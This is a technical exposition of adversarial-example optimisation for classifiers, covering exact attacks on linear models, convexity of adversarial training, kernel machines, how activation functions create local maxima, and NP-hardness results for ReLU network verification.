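The loss is lowest near δ = −0.38 and rises in both directions, so both ends of the interval are local maxima. Gradient ascent ends at −1 from any starting point below −0.38, a region that covers 31% of the interval. At −1, B's score is closer to the true class's score but still below it, so the model still classifies the input correctly. The adversarial examples are all above δ = 1/3, on the other side of the minimum.

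An attack that starts from the clean input succeeds in this example, but a small change to the constants makes it fail. If the logits of A and B are 3δ − 2.6 and −2δ − 2.1, the loss at δ = 0 increases as δ decreases. FGSM and PGD from zero therefore both go to −1, where the prediction is correct, although the model would predict A at +1, where A's logit is 0.4. So FGSM is exact for logistic regression, but not always for linear models with three or more classes.

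Using the margin instead of cross-entropy doesn't help. In the original example, the negative margin is the larger of 3δ − 1 and −2δ − 2.5. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = −0.3, so a search that starts to the left of that point also ends at δ = −1.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a non-convex optimisation problem and adds that the loss is not convex in δ in general, "unless of course f is linear in its input". The remark is correct, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and a convex function of linear functions is convex. But it doesn't imply that a linear model gives the attacker a convex problem. The loss in the three-class example is convex and still has a local maximum that traps gradient ascent.

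### One linear problem per wrong class

The attacker can still solve the three-class problem exactly by treating the wrong classes one at a time. For a wrong class j, the gap between its logit and the true class's logit is linear in δ. By the dual-norm formula, the largest gap that the budget allows is

(w_j − w_true)·x + b_j − b_true + ε‖w_j − w_true‖_q.

The attacker computes this number for every wrong class and uses the perturbation for the class with the largest one. If that number is positive, the perturbation causes an error. If all the numbers are negative, no allowed perturbation does, so the calculation also certifies robustness. The calculation is exact because maximising over δ and over the wrong classes gives the same value in either order.

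In the example, A's largest gap is 2, at δ = +1, and B's is −0.5, at δ = −1. These are the two local maxima that gradient ascent can find. The attacker now compares them directly, so the result doesn't depend on where the search starts. A model with K classes needs K − 1 such calculations, or nine for MNIST.

The same approach finds the nearest error, because the attacker can compute the distance to each wrong class's half-space separately and take the smallest. A's score is 1 below the correct class's at δ = 0 and gains 3 on it per unit of distance, so it overtakes at distance 1/3. B's score would need a distance of 1.25, which is outside the budget.

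This method maximises the worst gap between logits, which determines whether the model makes an error. It doesn't necessarily maximise cross-entropy, which also depends on the other classes. But with K classes, the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation is at most log(K − 1) (about 2.2 for ten classes) below the highest value possible within the budget.

The weighted-sum attack, with its penalty weight c, also becomes convex for a linear model once the attacker fixes a target class. Carlini and Wagner's penalty, the logit shortfall, is then the maximum of zero and several linear functions of δ, so it is convex in δ. Cross-entropy against the target label is convex in δ too. The attacker minimises either penalty, so convexity now helps.

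With A as the target in the example, the objective is |δ| + c·max(0, 1 − 3δ) throughout the interval. For any c above 1/3, its only minimum is at δ = 1/3, where A's shortfall reaches zero. Descent from δ = −1, where the untargeted attack got stuck, leads directly to this minimum. If the attacker would accept any wrong class, the penalty becomes the smallest of several shortfalls, which is generally not convex. Running the targeted attack once for each wrong class avoids this.

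### Training a linear model on its worst case

The dual-norm formula removes the inner maximisation from two-class adversarial training. For a loss h(m) that never increases with the margin, the trainer minimises the average over the training examples of

h( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q ).

If h is also convex, the worst-case loss is convex in w and b. The worst-case margin is concave because it is a linear function of the weights minus a norm. So at the midpoint of two weight settings, the worst-case margin is at least the average of its values at the two settings. Since h is non-increasing, the loss at the midpoint is at most h of that average, which is at most the average of the two losses because h is convex. The same reasoning applies at any other point between the two settings.

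A second argument doesn't require a monotone loss or only two classes. For any fixed δ, the loss on x + δ is a convex function of the weights, because the logits are linear in the weights. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these functions over all allowed δ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. This covers cross-entropy with many classes, where gradient ascent on δ can get stuck. In that case the training objective is convex, but there is no simple formula for its value.

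In the ℓ∞ case, the robust logistic loss resembles ordinary logistic regression with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues observe that adversarial training instead subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so the loss can still be small if the model is confident enough. In the worked example, the worst-case margin at ε = 0.1 is 0.4 and the robust loss is 0.51. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten raises the worst-case margin to 4 and cuts the robust loss to 0.02. With L1 weight decay of the same strength, the penalty would rise from 0.6 to 6.

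Weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are several classes. It treats each class's logit as if the attacker could perturb it independently, but a single δ usually can't align with every class's weight vector.

A convex function can have many minima, so convexity doesn't always determine which weights the trainer gets. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) studies such a least-squares problem, with more features than examples. Gradient descent and adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps separately, both fit the training data but arrive at different weights. With 120 positive and 80 negative training examples, Khoury's formulas give an ℓ∞ robustness, on correctly classified test inputs, of about 0.25 for the gradient-descent solution and 0.006 for the adaptive one.

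Training against an ℓ2 attack removes this ambiguity. Khoury proves that the worst-case squared loss is convex everywhere, and strictly convex except along at most two line segments. For all but one value of the attack budget, the gradient is non-zero along those segments, so the loss has a unique minimum that any reasonable algorithm will find.

### How fast the convex problem can be solved

The norm in the ℓ∞ training objective has a kink wherever a weight is zero, which slows gradient descent. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that FGSM computes each attack exactly during training, but the guaranteed bound on the error after k steps shrinks only like 1/√k.

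Their alternative adds one variable, t, to stand in for the norm. The loss becomes a smooth function of the weights and t, and the kink moves into a constraint that t must be at least as large as the scaled norm. Projected gradient descent, used here on the weights instead of the input, handles the constraint. The guaranteed error after k steps shrinks like 1/k, or like 1/k² with momentum. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about a million steps at a rate of 1/√k, a thousand at 1/k and about thirty at 1/k².

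Ribeiro and colleagues also built a solver for regression and tested it by predicting traits of 504 lines of wheat from their whole genomes. The solver took less than five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose convex optimisation package, had not converged after a day. Adversarial training predicted the traits no better than the lasso, a standard sparse regression method. It explained 35% of the variance and the lasso 38%, with widely overlapping ranges, but it used a default budget, whereas the lasso needed cross-validation to set its penalty.

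Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show how badly plain gradient descent can do on the same kind of convex objective. They study the ℓ∞ logistic loss on data that some linear model can classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. With any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. The loss on any given dataset also falls roughly like 1/t after t steps, but no single rate covers all datasets. For any sufficiently large T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, for every step size. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

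Their dataset contains one example with one large coordinate and a huge number of tiny ones, each smaller than the attack budget. The best robust model gives the tiny coordinates zero weight, but gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and the small errors add up. With a budget of 1, this extreme construction applies from T = 65, where it already needs about 286 million coordinates.

The kink also matters more here than the convex problem itself. The standard guarantee for projected gradient descent on Ribeiro and colleagues' smooth version doesn't get worse as Feng and Paudice add tiny coordinates, so its bound on the loss still goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

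### Counting errors remains hard

All these training results concern convex losses, but finding the weights that minimize the number of worst-case errors can be intractable, even though the attack on a linear classifier is still a one-line formula.

Diakonikolas and colleagues study linear classifiers without a constant term. By the dual-norm formula, such a classifier makes a worst-case error on an example when its margin y(w·x), divided by ‖w‖_q, is less than the budget ε. If some weights make no worst-case errors, finding them is easy because each example imposes a convex constraint, y(w·x) ≥ ε‖w‖_q, and training only requires satisfying all of these constraints together. Earlier work they cite gives polynomial-time algorithms for this case.

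When labels are noisy, the trainer must also decide which examples to get wrong. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for inputs in the box from −1 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably output a linear classifier whose worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The result assumes that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. Its proof starts from the known hardness of fitting a linear classifier to noisy labels without an attacker, so most of the difficulty comes from minimising the number of errors rather than from the perturbations.

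The problem becomes more manageable if the trainer accepts a classifier that is robust to a slightly smaller budget than the one used to define the best possible error, say 10% smaller, and whose error is slightly higher than that best value, say by a factor of 1.1. For an ℓ2 budget γ and inputs of length at most 1, the running time is then polynomial in the number of dimensions d, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/γ². For an ℓ∞ budget, the running time grows as d raised to a power proportional to 1/γ².

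Under a stronger complexity assumption, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that no algorithm that outputs a linear classifier can do substantially better in the ℓ∞ case when the reduction in the budget is small enough. Training against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore harder than training against ℓ2 attacks, even though the formula for the attack is equally simple in both cases. Using a convex surrogate avoids this difficulty, but it may give weights that don't minimise the worst-case error, since no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear models.

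### Kernel machines: linear in the weights only

The trainer's problem is convex because the model is linear in its weights, and the attacker's formula works because the model is linear in its input. Logistic regression has both properties, which makes it easy to confuse them. A kernel machine usually has only the first. Its score is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, the α values are the trained weights, and the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is highest when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The score is linear in α whatever the kernel is. It is linear in x only for special choices such as K(x, z) = x·z.

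For example, suppose the input is one number and the score is e^(−x²) − e^(−(x−2)²) − ½e^(−(x+2)²). Fitting the three coefficients by logistic regression is a convex problem. An attacker who starts near x = 0 with a budget of 3 faces two separate dips in the score, to about −0.98 near x = 2 and about −0.48 near x = −2. Gradient descent on the score ends in one or the other depending on where it starts. (A stack of linear layers has the opposite combination: it is linear in its input but not in all its weights jointly.)

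Yadav and colleagues call the adversarial training of kernel machines a "challenging non-convex problem". The non-convex part is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation. For any fixed perturbation, a convex loss is convex in the function f, and taking the maximum over perturbations preserves convexity, so the worst-case loss is also convex in f. But the trainer can't evaluate that loss exactly, because nobody has a formula for the worst perturbation.

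They avoid this problem by replacing f near each training input with a linear approximation, so the dual norm applies again. For two classes and the logistic loss, training minimises the ordinary loss plus ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖_q at each training input, and a regularisation term. The gradient of f at a fixed input is linear in α, so this objective is convex. The approximation ignores the curvature of f, so it is reliable only for small budgets. With more than two classes, their method saves memory by writing some coefficients as products of two unknowns, which makes the training problem non-convex in the weights as well.

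The paper's main experiments compare kernel machines with neural networks under attack, and some of the differences are large. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, with an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss and no adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy. Two adversarially trained networks did worse: LeNet, a small convolutional network, kept 28.0%, and a fully connected network kept 20.1%.

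However, kernel machines with the same Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5% when trained with the squared loss and 16.2% with the hinge loss. Like the logistic version, both are linear in α and non-linear in x, so that structure can't explain why the logistic version was more robust. The logistic version also had lower accuracy on clean images than almost every other model, and a less accurate classifier can look robust because it responds weakly to its input.

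Another of their tests partly controls for clean accuracy by using 388 FashionMNIST images (small pictures of clothing) that every model classified correctly. They estimated the smallest successful perturbation for each image and model. For the median image, fooling the logistic kernel machine took a larger perturbation than fooling either adversarially trained network.

The evidence comes mostly from small greyscale images. In a limited set of experiments on CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of five two-class problems, by up to 4 percentage points, but LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines to ℓ∞ attacks. Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier study in which support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and they attribute the robustness in their own results partly to careful tuning.

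The attacks may also have missed errors. Yadav and colleagues used two gradient attacks and one that estimates the gradient from loss values alone, but all three maximised cross-entropy. For most models, the third attack's results gave no evidence that the gradients were misleading. The exception was a set of classifiers that use randomly chosen features to approximate the Laplacian kernel, which is more sharply peaked than the Gaussian. On these classifiers, the third attack found many errors that the gradient attacks had missed, so their high robust accuracy under the gradient attacks was partly due to failed searches.

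## Activation functions: how one non-linear layer creates local maxima

A neural network is non-linear because each hidden unit applies a non-linear activation function σ to a weighted sum of its inputs. Without activation functions, a network of any depth is a linear model, so the exact attacks on linear models work on it. A single hidden layer with activation functions can give the attacker's objective several local maxima, even when there are only two classes.

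### Curvature in one hidden layer

Take a network with n hidden units and the objective

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The attacker wants to increase g, which equals the negative margin up to a constant. If the network has two logits, aⱼ is the unit's weight to the wrong class minus its weight to the true class.

Write zⱼ for wⱼ·x + bⱼ. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input, Σ aⱼσ′(zⱼ)wⱼ, and differentiating again gives the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian:

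∇²g(x) = Σ aⱼ σ″(zⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use the same formula. It is easiest to read along a single direction. If the input moves in a direction v of length 1, the second derivative of g is

Σ aⱼ σ″(zⱼ) (wⱼ·v)².

The squared factor is never negative, so each unit bends g upward or downward according to the signs of aⱼ and σ″. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is an activation whose second derivative is positive everywhere. For a softplus network, the output weights therefore settle the matter in two cases:

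- If every aⱼ is positive or zero, g is convex.
- If every aⱼ is negative or zero, g is concave, and the attack is easy.

When the output weights have mixed signs, g can bend upward in one place and downward in another, and it is usually neither convex nor concave. Mixed signs are normal because ordinary training doesn't force the output weights to share a sign.

When a network separates two classes with a single score, the attacker tries to lower the score for images of one class and raise it for images of the other. If the score is a convex function of the image, the attacker is maximising a concave function in the first case and a convex function in the second.

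The formula also limits the curvature. If M is the largest value of |σ″|, the second derivative of g in any direction is at most M·Σ|aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₂². Upward curvature can bring an error closer than it would be if g were linear. Suppose g has to rise by c to cause an error, its gradient has length G, and its curvature is at most ν. A step of length r then raises g by at most Gr + ½νr². With c = G = 1, the nearest error is at distance 1 if g is linear, but it could be as close as 0.73 if ν = 1 and 0.5 if ν = 4. Singla and colleagues use a bound of this form, which assumes that the network is approximately quadratic near the image.

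Maximising the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + eᵍ), instead of g adds upward curvature. If s is the probability of the wrong class, the Hessian of the loss is s∇²g + s(1 − s)∇g∇gᵀ. The second term is never negative in any direction, so the loss can fail to be concave even where g is linear or concave. With two classes, as before, the loss and g have their maxima at the same points.

### ReLU networks bend only at their kinks

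For ReLU, max(0, z), the second derivative is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian formula therefore gives zero for almost every input, even though g isn't linear. The slope of g changes only on the hyperplanes wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0, where a unit switches on or off, and g is linear between them. When a search moving in direction v crosses one of these hyperplanes, the slope of g along v changes by aⱼ|wⱼ·v|, which is an increase if aⱼ is positive and a decrease if aⱼ is negative.

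A downward kink can create a peak inside the allowed set. For example, let

g(δ) = relu(δ) − 2·relu(δ − 0.4) + 4·relu(δ − 0.8), with |δ| ≤ 1.

The slope of g is 0 below δ = 0, 1 from 0 to 0.4, −1 from 0.4 to 0.8, and 3 above 0.8. A search that starts at δ = 0.1 climbs to the local maximum at δ = 0.4, where g is 0.4, and goes no further. With a fixed step size, it steps back and forth across the kink there. The highest value of g is 0.6, at δ = 1.

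Grouping the units by the sign of their output weights writes g as p − q, where

p = relu(δ) + 4·relu(δ − 0.8) and q = 2·relu(δ − 0.4).

Both p and q are convex. The same grouping works for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, so its output is always a difference of two convex functions. Maximising −q alone would be easy because it is concave, but adding p makes the problem hard. An attacker can replace p with its tangent at the current point, maximise the resulting concave function exactly, and repeat from the new point. Because the tangent never lies above p, no round can lower g, but the procedure can still stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Starting from δ = 0.1, it also ends at 0.4.

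### Two units that trap an attack

If σ never decreases, one hidden unit can't produce two separate peaks, since g then depends on x through a single monotone function of w·x. Two units are enough. Let the attack objective be

h(δ) = relu(2δ − 1) + 0.4·relu(−δ) − 0.5, with |δ| ≤ 1,

where a positive value means an error. The clean input, δ = 0, has h = −0.5, so the classifier gets it right. The errors are the perturbations above 0.75. A gradient attack with small steps behaves as follows.

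| Starting point | Slope | Where the search ends | h there | Share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −0.4 | δ = −1 | −0.1 (correct) | 50% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | does not move | −0.5 (correct) | 25% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | δ = +1 | +0.5 (error) | 25% |

The attack succeeds only from starting points above 0.5. It also fails from the clean input, which lies on a kink where most software sets the slope of ReLU to 0, so neither FGSM nor PGD changes the input.

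Both output weights in this example are positive, so h is convex. An attacker maximizing h can get stuck at a local maximum, as with cross-entropy on a linear model with three classes, but here the hidden layer causes the problem and there is also a plateau. The attacker could again solve a separate linear problem on each piece of the function. That is trivial with three pieces and one pixel, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

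The attacker gets no warning when the search stops in the wrong place. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure of how far an attack is from finishing, ε‖∇‖₁ − δ·∇, where ∇ is the current gradient. It is the most that the loss could still rise within the box if the gradient stayed the same throughout. In the example, it is 0.2 at δ = −0.5 and zero at −1, at +1 and everywhere inside the plateau. A zero therefore shows that the search has stopped, but two of the three outcomes where it occurs are failures.

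Now replace ReLU with softplus. Softplus is always larger than ReLU, so with the old constant the clean input would already be an error. A constant of −0.9 corrects this:

h(δ) = softplus(2δ − 1) + 0.4·softplus(−δ) − 0.9.

The slope is 2·sigmoid(2δ − 1) − 0.4·sigmoid(−δ), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is zero only at the minimum, δ ≈ −0.48, so the plateau is gone. Every start above that point, about 74% of the interval, now climbs to δ = 1, where h is 0.54, so the attack from the clean input succeeds. But the second maximum remains. Starts below −0.48 climb to δ = −1, where h is −0.33 and the prediction is correct.

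How much smoothing helps depends on how smooth the function is. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, use a softplus with adjustable sharpness, log(1 + e^(αz))/α. Its largest second derivative is α/4, and it approaches ReLU as α grows. With α = 10 in the example, the minimum moves to δ ≈ 0.28 and only 36% of starts succeed. For α above about 2.2, an attack from the clean input goes to the wrong end. As α grows further, the share of successful starts approaches a third, not the 25% of ReLU. On what used to be the plateau, the slope is tiny but not zero, and PGD with sign steps needs only its sign. (In a computer, rounding eventually turns such a slope into an exact zero.)

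### How the common activations differ

Most networks in the adversarial-examples literature use one of six activations. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Activation | Formula | Range of slopes | Largest \|σ″\| | Where it is flat or nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 or 1 | none (slope jumps by 1 at 0) | everywhere below 0 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | far below 0 |
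| SiLU | z·sigmoid(z) | −0.10 to 1.10 | 0.50 | far below 0 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.13 to 1.13 | 0.80 | far below 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 | far from 0 on both sides |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 0.77 | far from 0 on both sides |

Only ReLU and softplus are convex. For the other four, σ″ changes sign, so the output weights alone don't determine whether g is convex or concave. A sigmoid or tanh unit with a positive output weight adds a term to g that is convex where z is negative and concave where z is positive.

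SiLU and GELU aren't monotone either, so a single unit can trap an attack at a local maximum. SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28 and rises back towards zero as z decreases further. Suppose the budget lets z range from −4 to 1 and the attacker wants a high SiLU output. A search that moves uphill from z = −2 ends at z = −4, where the output is −0.07, although the output at z = 1 is 0.73.

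The fourth column is a poor guide to the curvature of a whole network unless the networks being compared have similar weights. For example, tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. Replacing tanh with sigmoid, doubling the incoming and outgoing weights of the hidden units, and adjusting a constant leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so an attacker faces the same optimization problem. The largest second derivative of tanh is eight times that of sigmoid, but the new weights offset this in the curvature formula, where the squared incoming weights grow by a factor of four and the outgoing weights by a factor of two.

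Singla and colleagues compare activation functions in trained networks. They rank four smooth activations by maximum second derivative, from highest to lowest: LiSHT (z·tanh z), GELU, Mish (a close relative of SiLU) and SiLU. For leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero, they use the difference between its two slopes as a substitute for curvature. In adversarially trained networks, activations with larger second derivatives also gave larger curvature with respect to the input. This result does not by itself show how the activation affects robustness.

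Flat regions cause a different problem from multiple peaks: they leave an attack with little or no gradient to follow. If every hidden ReLU unit is off at and around the starting point, the gradient is exactly zero. Sigmoid and tanh units flatten at both large positive and large negative inputs, so large weights can leave almost all of them with tiny slopes. A step that uses only the gradient's sign still works with a tiny slope, but in 32-bit arithmetic the computed slope of a sigmoid with output s, s(1 − s), becomes exactly zero once its input z exceeds about 17.

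### Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard

The two-unit example has only one pixel, so an attacker could try both ends of its range. With many pixels, nobody knows an efficient method that always works. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The yes-or-no problem here is verification, which means determining exactly whether any allowed input makes the network produce a given kind of output, such as a wrong label.

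Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave an NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each consisting of three variables or negated variables, and the task is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true entry. The proof turns the formula into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
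2. A negated variable becomes 1 − x.
3. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
4. The output is the sum over the clauses.

When every input is 0 or 1, the output equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy the formula. An algorithm that could always decide whether the network can reach that value could therefore solve 3-SAT.

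However, this construction breaks when real-valued inputs lie between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small constant ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this doesn't work, because the expression is already in that range for every x between 0 and 1. They replaced it with relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

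Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed an input as the short proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that its numbers need only a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which units are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear and the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of possible lists. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, trying every list takes polynomial time.

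Their next result shows that one hidden layer is enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they build

g(x) = Σ [relu(½ − xᵢ) + relu(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The question is whether g reaches n/2 when every input is between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most n/2, and it gets there only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second is zero only if every clause is satisfied. So g reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. This is the attack problem for an image whose pixels are all ½, with an ℓ∞ budget of ½.

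The construction also shows how a local search can get stuck on such a problem. If a setting of the variables violates one clause, which contains three different variables, and satisfies all the others, then g = n/2 − 1. Moving that clause's pixels towards satisfying it reduces both sums by the same amount, so g stays the same, and moving any other pixel lowers g. No nearby point has a higher g, so every such setting is a local maximum.

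The problem can be hard even when every output weight is positive. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a convex case based on max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each node has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and g is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges. Each absolute value is relu(xᵢ − xⱼ) + relu(xⱼ − xᵢ), so every output weight is +1. The maximum of g is the size of the largest cut. For a square of four nodes, the inputs (0, 1, 0, 1) cut all four edges. The inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) cut only two, but no small change to them raises g.

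Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the size of the smallest adversarial ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, which was already known to have the same limit.

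In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied whether the problem is easier when the network has few inputs. With one hidden layer of n ReLU units and d inputs, the number of linear regions grows at most like nᵈ, and an attacker can solve a linear program on each. For 100 units, that is at most 5,051 regions with two inputs but about 19 trillion with ten. They prove that this exponential dependence on d is essentially unavoidable, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT can't be solved in much less than exponential time. They also show that approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation must distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, however small.

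All this hardness comes from the activation function. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that the verification problems in the earlier literature are solvable in polynomial time when every unit computes the identity. Wurm also proves that when the unknowns are the weights, the problem is hard even with identity units. Deciding whether some choice of weights, each within a small interval, produces a given output is complete for ∃ℝ. This class contains NP, is probably larger, and consists of the problems that can be translated into deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The polynomials arise because the weights of different layers are multiplied together.

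### Smooth activations do not remove the hardness

For sigmoid and tanh networks, exact verification might be impossible. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that a verification algorithm that is always correct exists for these networks if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Whether the second algorithm exists is Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* (2018) shows that a verification algorithm that is always correct does exist, under mild assumptions on the weights.

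This difference from ReLU matters to someone who wants a proof in every case, but hardly to an attacker, because it concerns outputs that may equal a threshold exactly or differ from it by an arbitrarily small amount. Isac and colleagues note that if the answer may be off by a fixed tolerance, the problem becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLU.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for very narrow networks. It replaces a ReLU network with a smooth-activation network that is two units wider per layer and whose output differs by at most a quarter of the tolerance. This turns any hard problem for ReLU networks with that tolerance into a hard problem for smooth networks. For example, the adjustable softplus never differs from ReLU by more than log 2/α, and a network can achieve any sharpness α by scaling its weights, so smoothness helps only if the weights are also limited.

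### Hard instances and ordinary networks

Assuming P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof shows that no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but not how common the hard instances are. The networks in these proofs are constructed to encode logic puzzles, not trained on data like ordinary networks. Soltanalian states explicitly that the paper's theorem is not a claim that typical trained networks are usually hard.

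Two of the results suggest that the hard networks don't depend on perfectly aligned weights. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and constants come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number, which can be any size. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant of a network with one hidden layer. Even with this noise, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The construction starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or violate at least 10% of their clauses under every assignment, and the noise is too small to close the gap between the two cases. However, these noisy networks still encode logic puzzles, so they are very different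 from trained classifiers.

An attacker also has an easier task than a verifier, because it doesn't have to prove anything about robust images and can fail on a few of the non-robust ones. In Sälzer and Lange's network, a near-solution fails only because the threshold is exactly n/2. If the threshold were n/2 − 1, all those local maxima would be successful attacks.

The difficulty also depends on the size of the budget. Within an ℓp budget ε, the input to unit j can change by at most ε‖wⱼ‖_q, by the dual-norm formula. If |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| is larger than that, the unit can't cross its kink, so it behaves like a linear function. If this holds for all units, g is linear on the whole allowed set and FGSM finds its maximum. If k units can cross, solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs finds the maximum, however many units the network has. The hardness proofs let the inputs range over the whole interval from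 0 to 1, or over all real numbers, so that many units can cross.

Weng and colleagues exploit the same distinction to certify robustness. A unit that can't cross its kink stays as it is. For a unit whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, they enclose ReLU between two parallel lines,

uz/(u − l) ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and propagate the resulting linear bounds through the network. On small networks where Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues, could compute the true smallest perturbation, the certified distance was within a factor of two to three of it, and the method was more than 10,000 times faster. Their own theorem rules out a guarantee of this kind for all networks (strictly, for ℓ1 perturbations), but these networks were evidently not the worst case. Exact verification was slow even on small networks, though. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex could take a few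 hours on a single input for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

### A distance penalty that makes the attack concave

Instead of accepting local maxima, one can change the attack problem so that it has only one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the hard budget with a penalty on distance. With half the squared ℓ2 distance as the cost, the attacker maximises

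L(x + δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂²,

where γ is a positive weight. The penalty lowers the curvature by γ in every direction. If the upward curvature of the loss is never more than some number K, the penalised objective has curvature of at most K − γ. For γ > K it is strongly concave, meaning that it bends downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent reaches it quickly from any start.

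For the softplus example, the one-layer formula gives K ≤ 0.25 × (1 × 2² + 0.4 × 1²) = 1.1, just above the true largest curvature of 1.09. With γ = 1.5, the penalised objective has only one maximum, at δ ≈ 0.73. This is past 0.52, where the errors begin, so every starting point now leads to an adversarial example, compared with 74% before.

With γ = 2, however, the only maximum is at δ ≈ 0.33, where the prediction is still correct, so an attack that finds the exact maximum still misses the error. In this example, any penalty weight between 1.1 and about 1.67 guarantees that the objective is concave and puts its maximum at an error. Other networks may have no such range, because the maximum of a strongly concave objective can't be far from the clean input. The distance is at most G/(γ − K), where G is the length of the loss gradient at the clean input. At γ = 2K, for instance, the distance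 is at most G/K. If K bounds the curvature in both directions, the gradient can change by at most G over that distance. The penalty removes the other maxima largely by keeping the attacker in a region where the loss is not far from linear.

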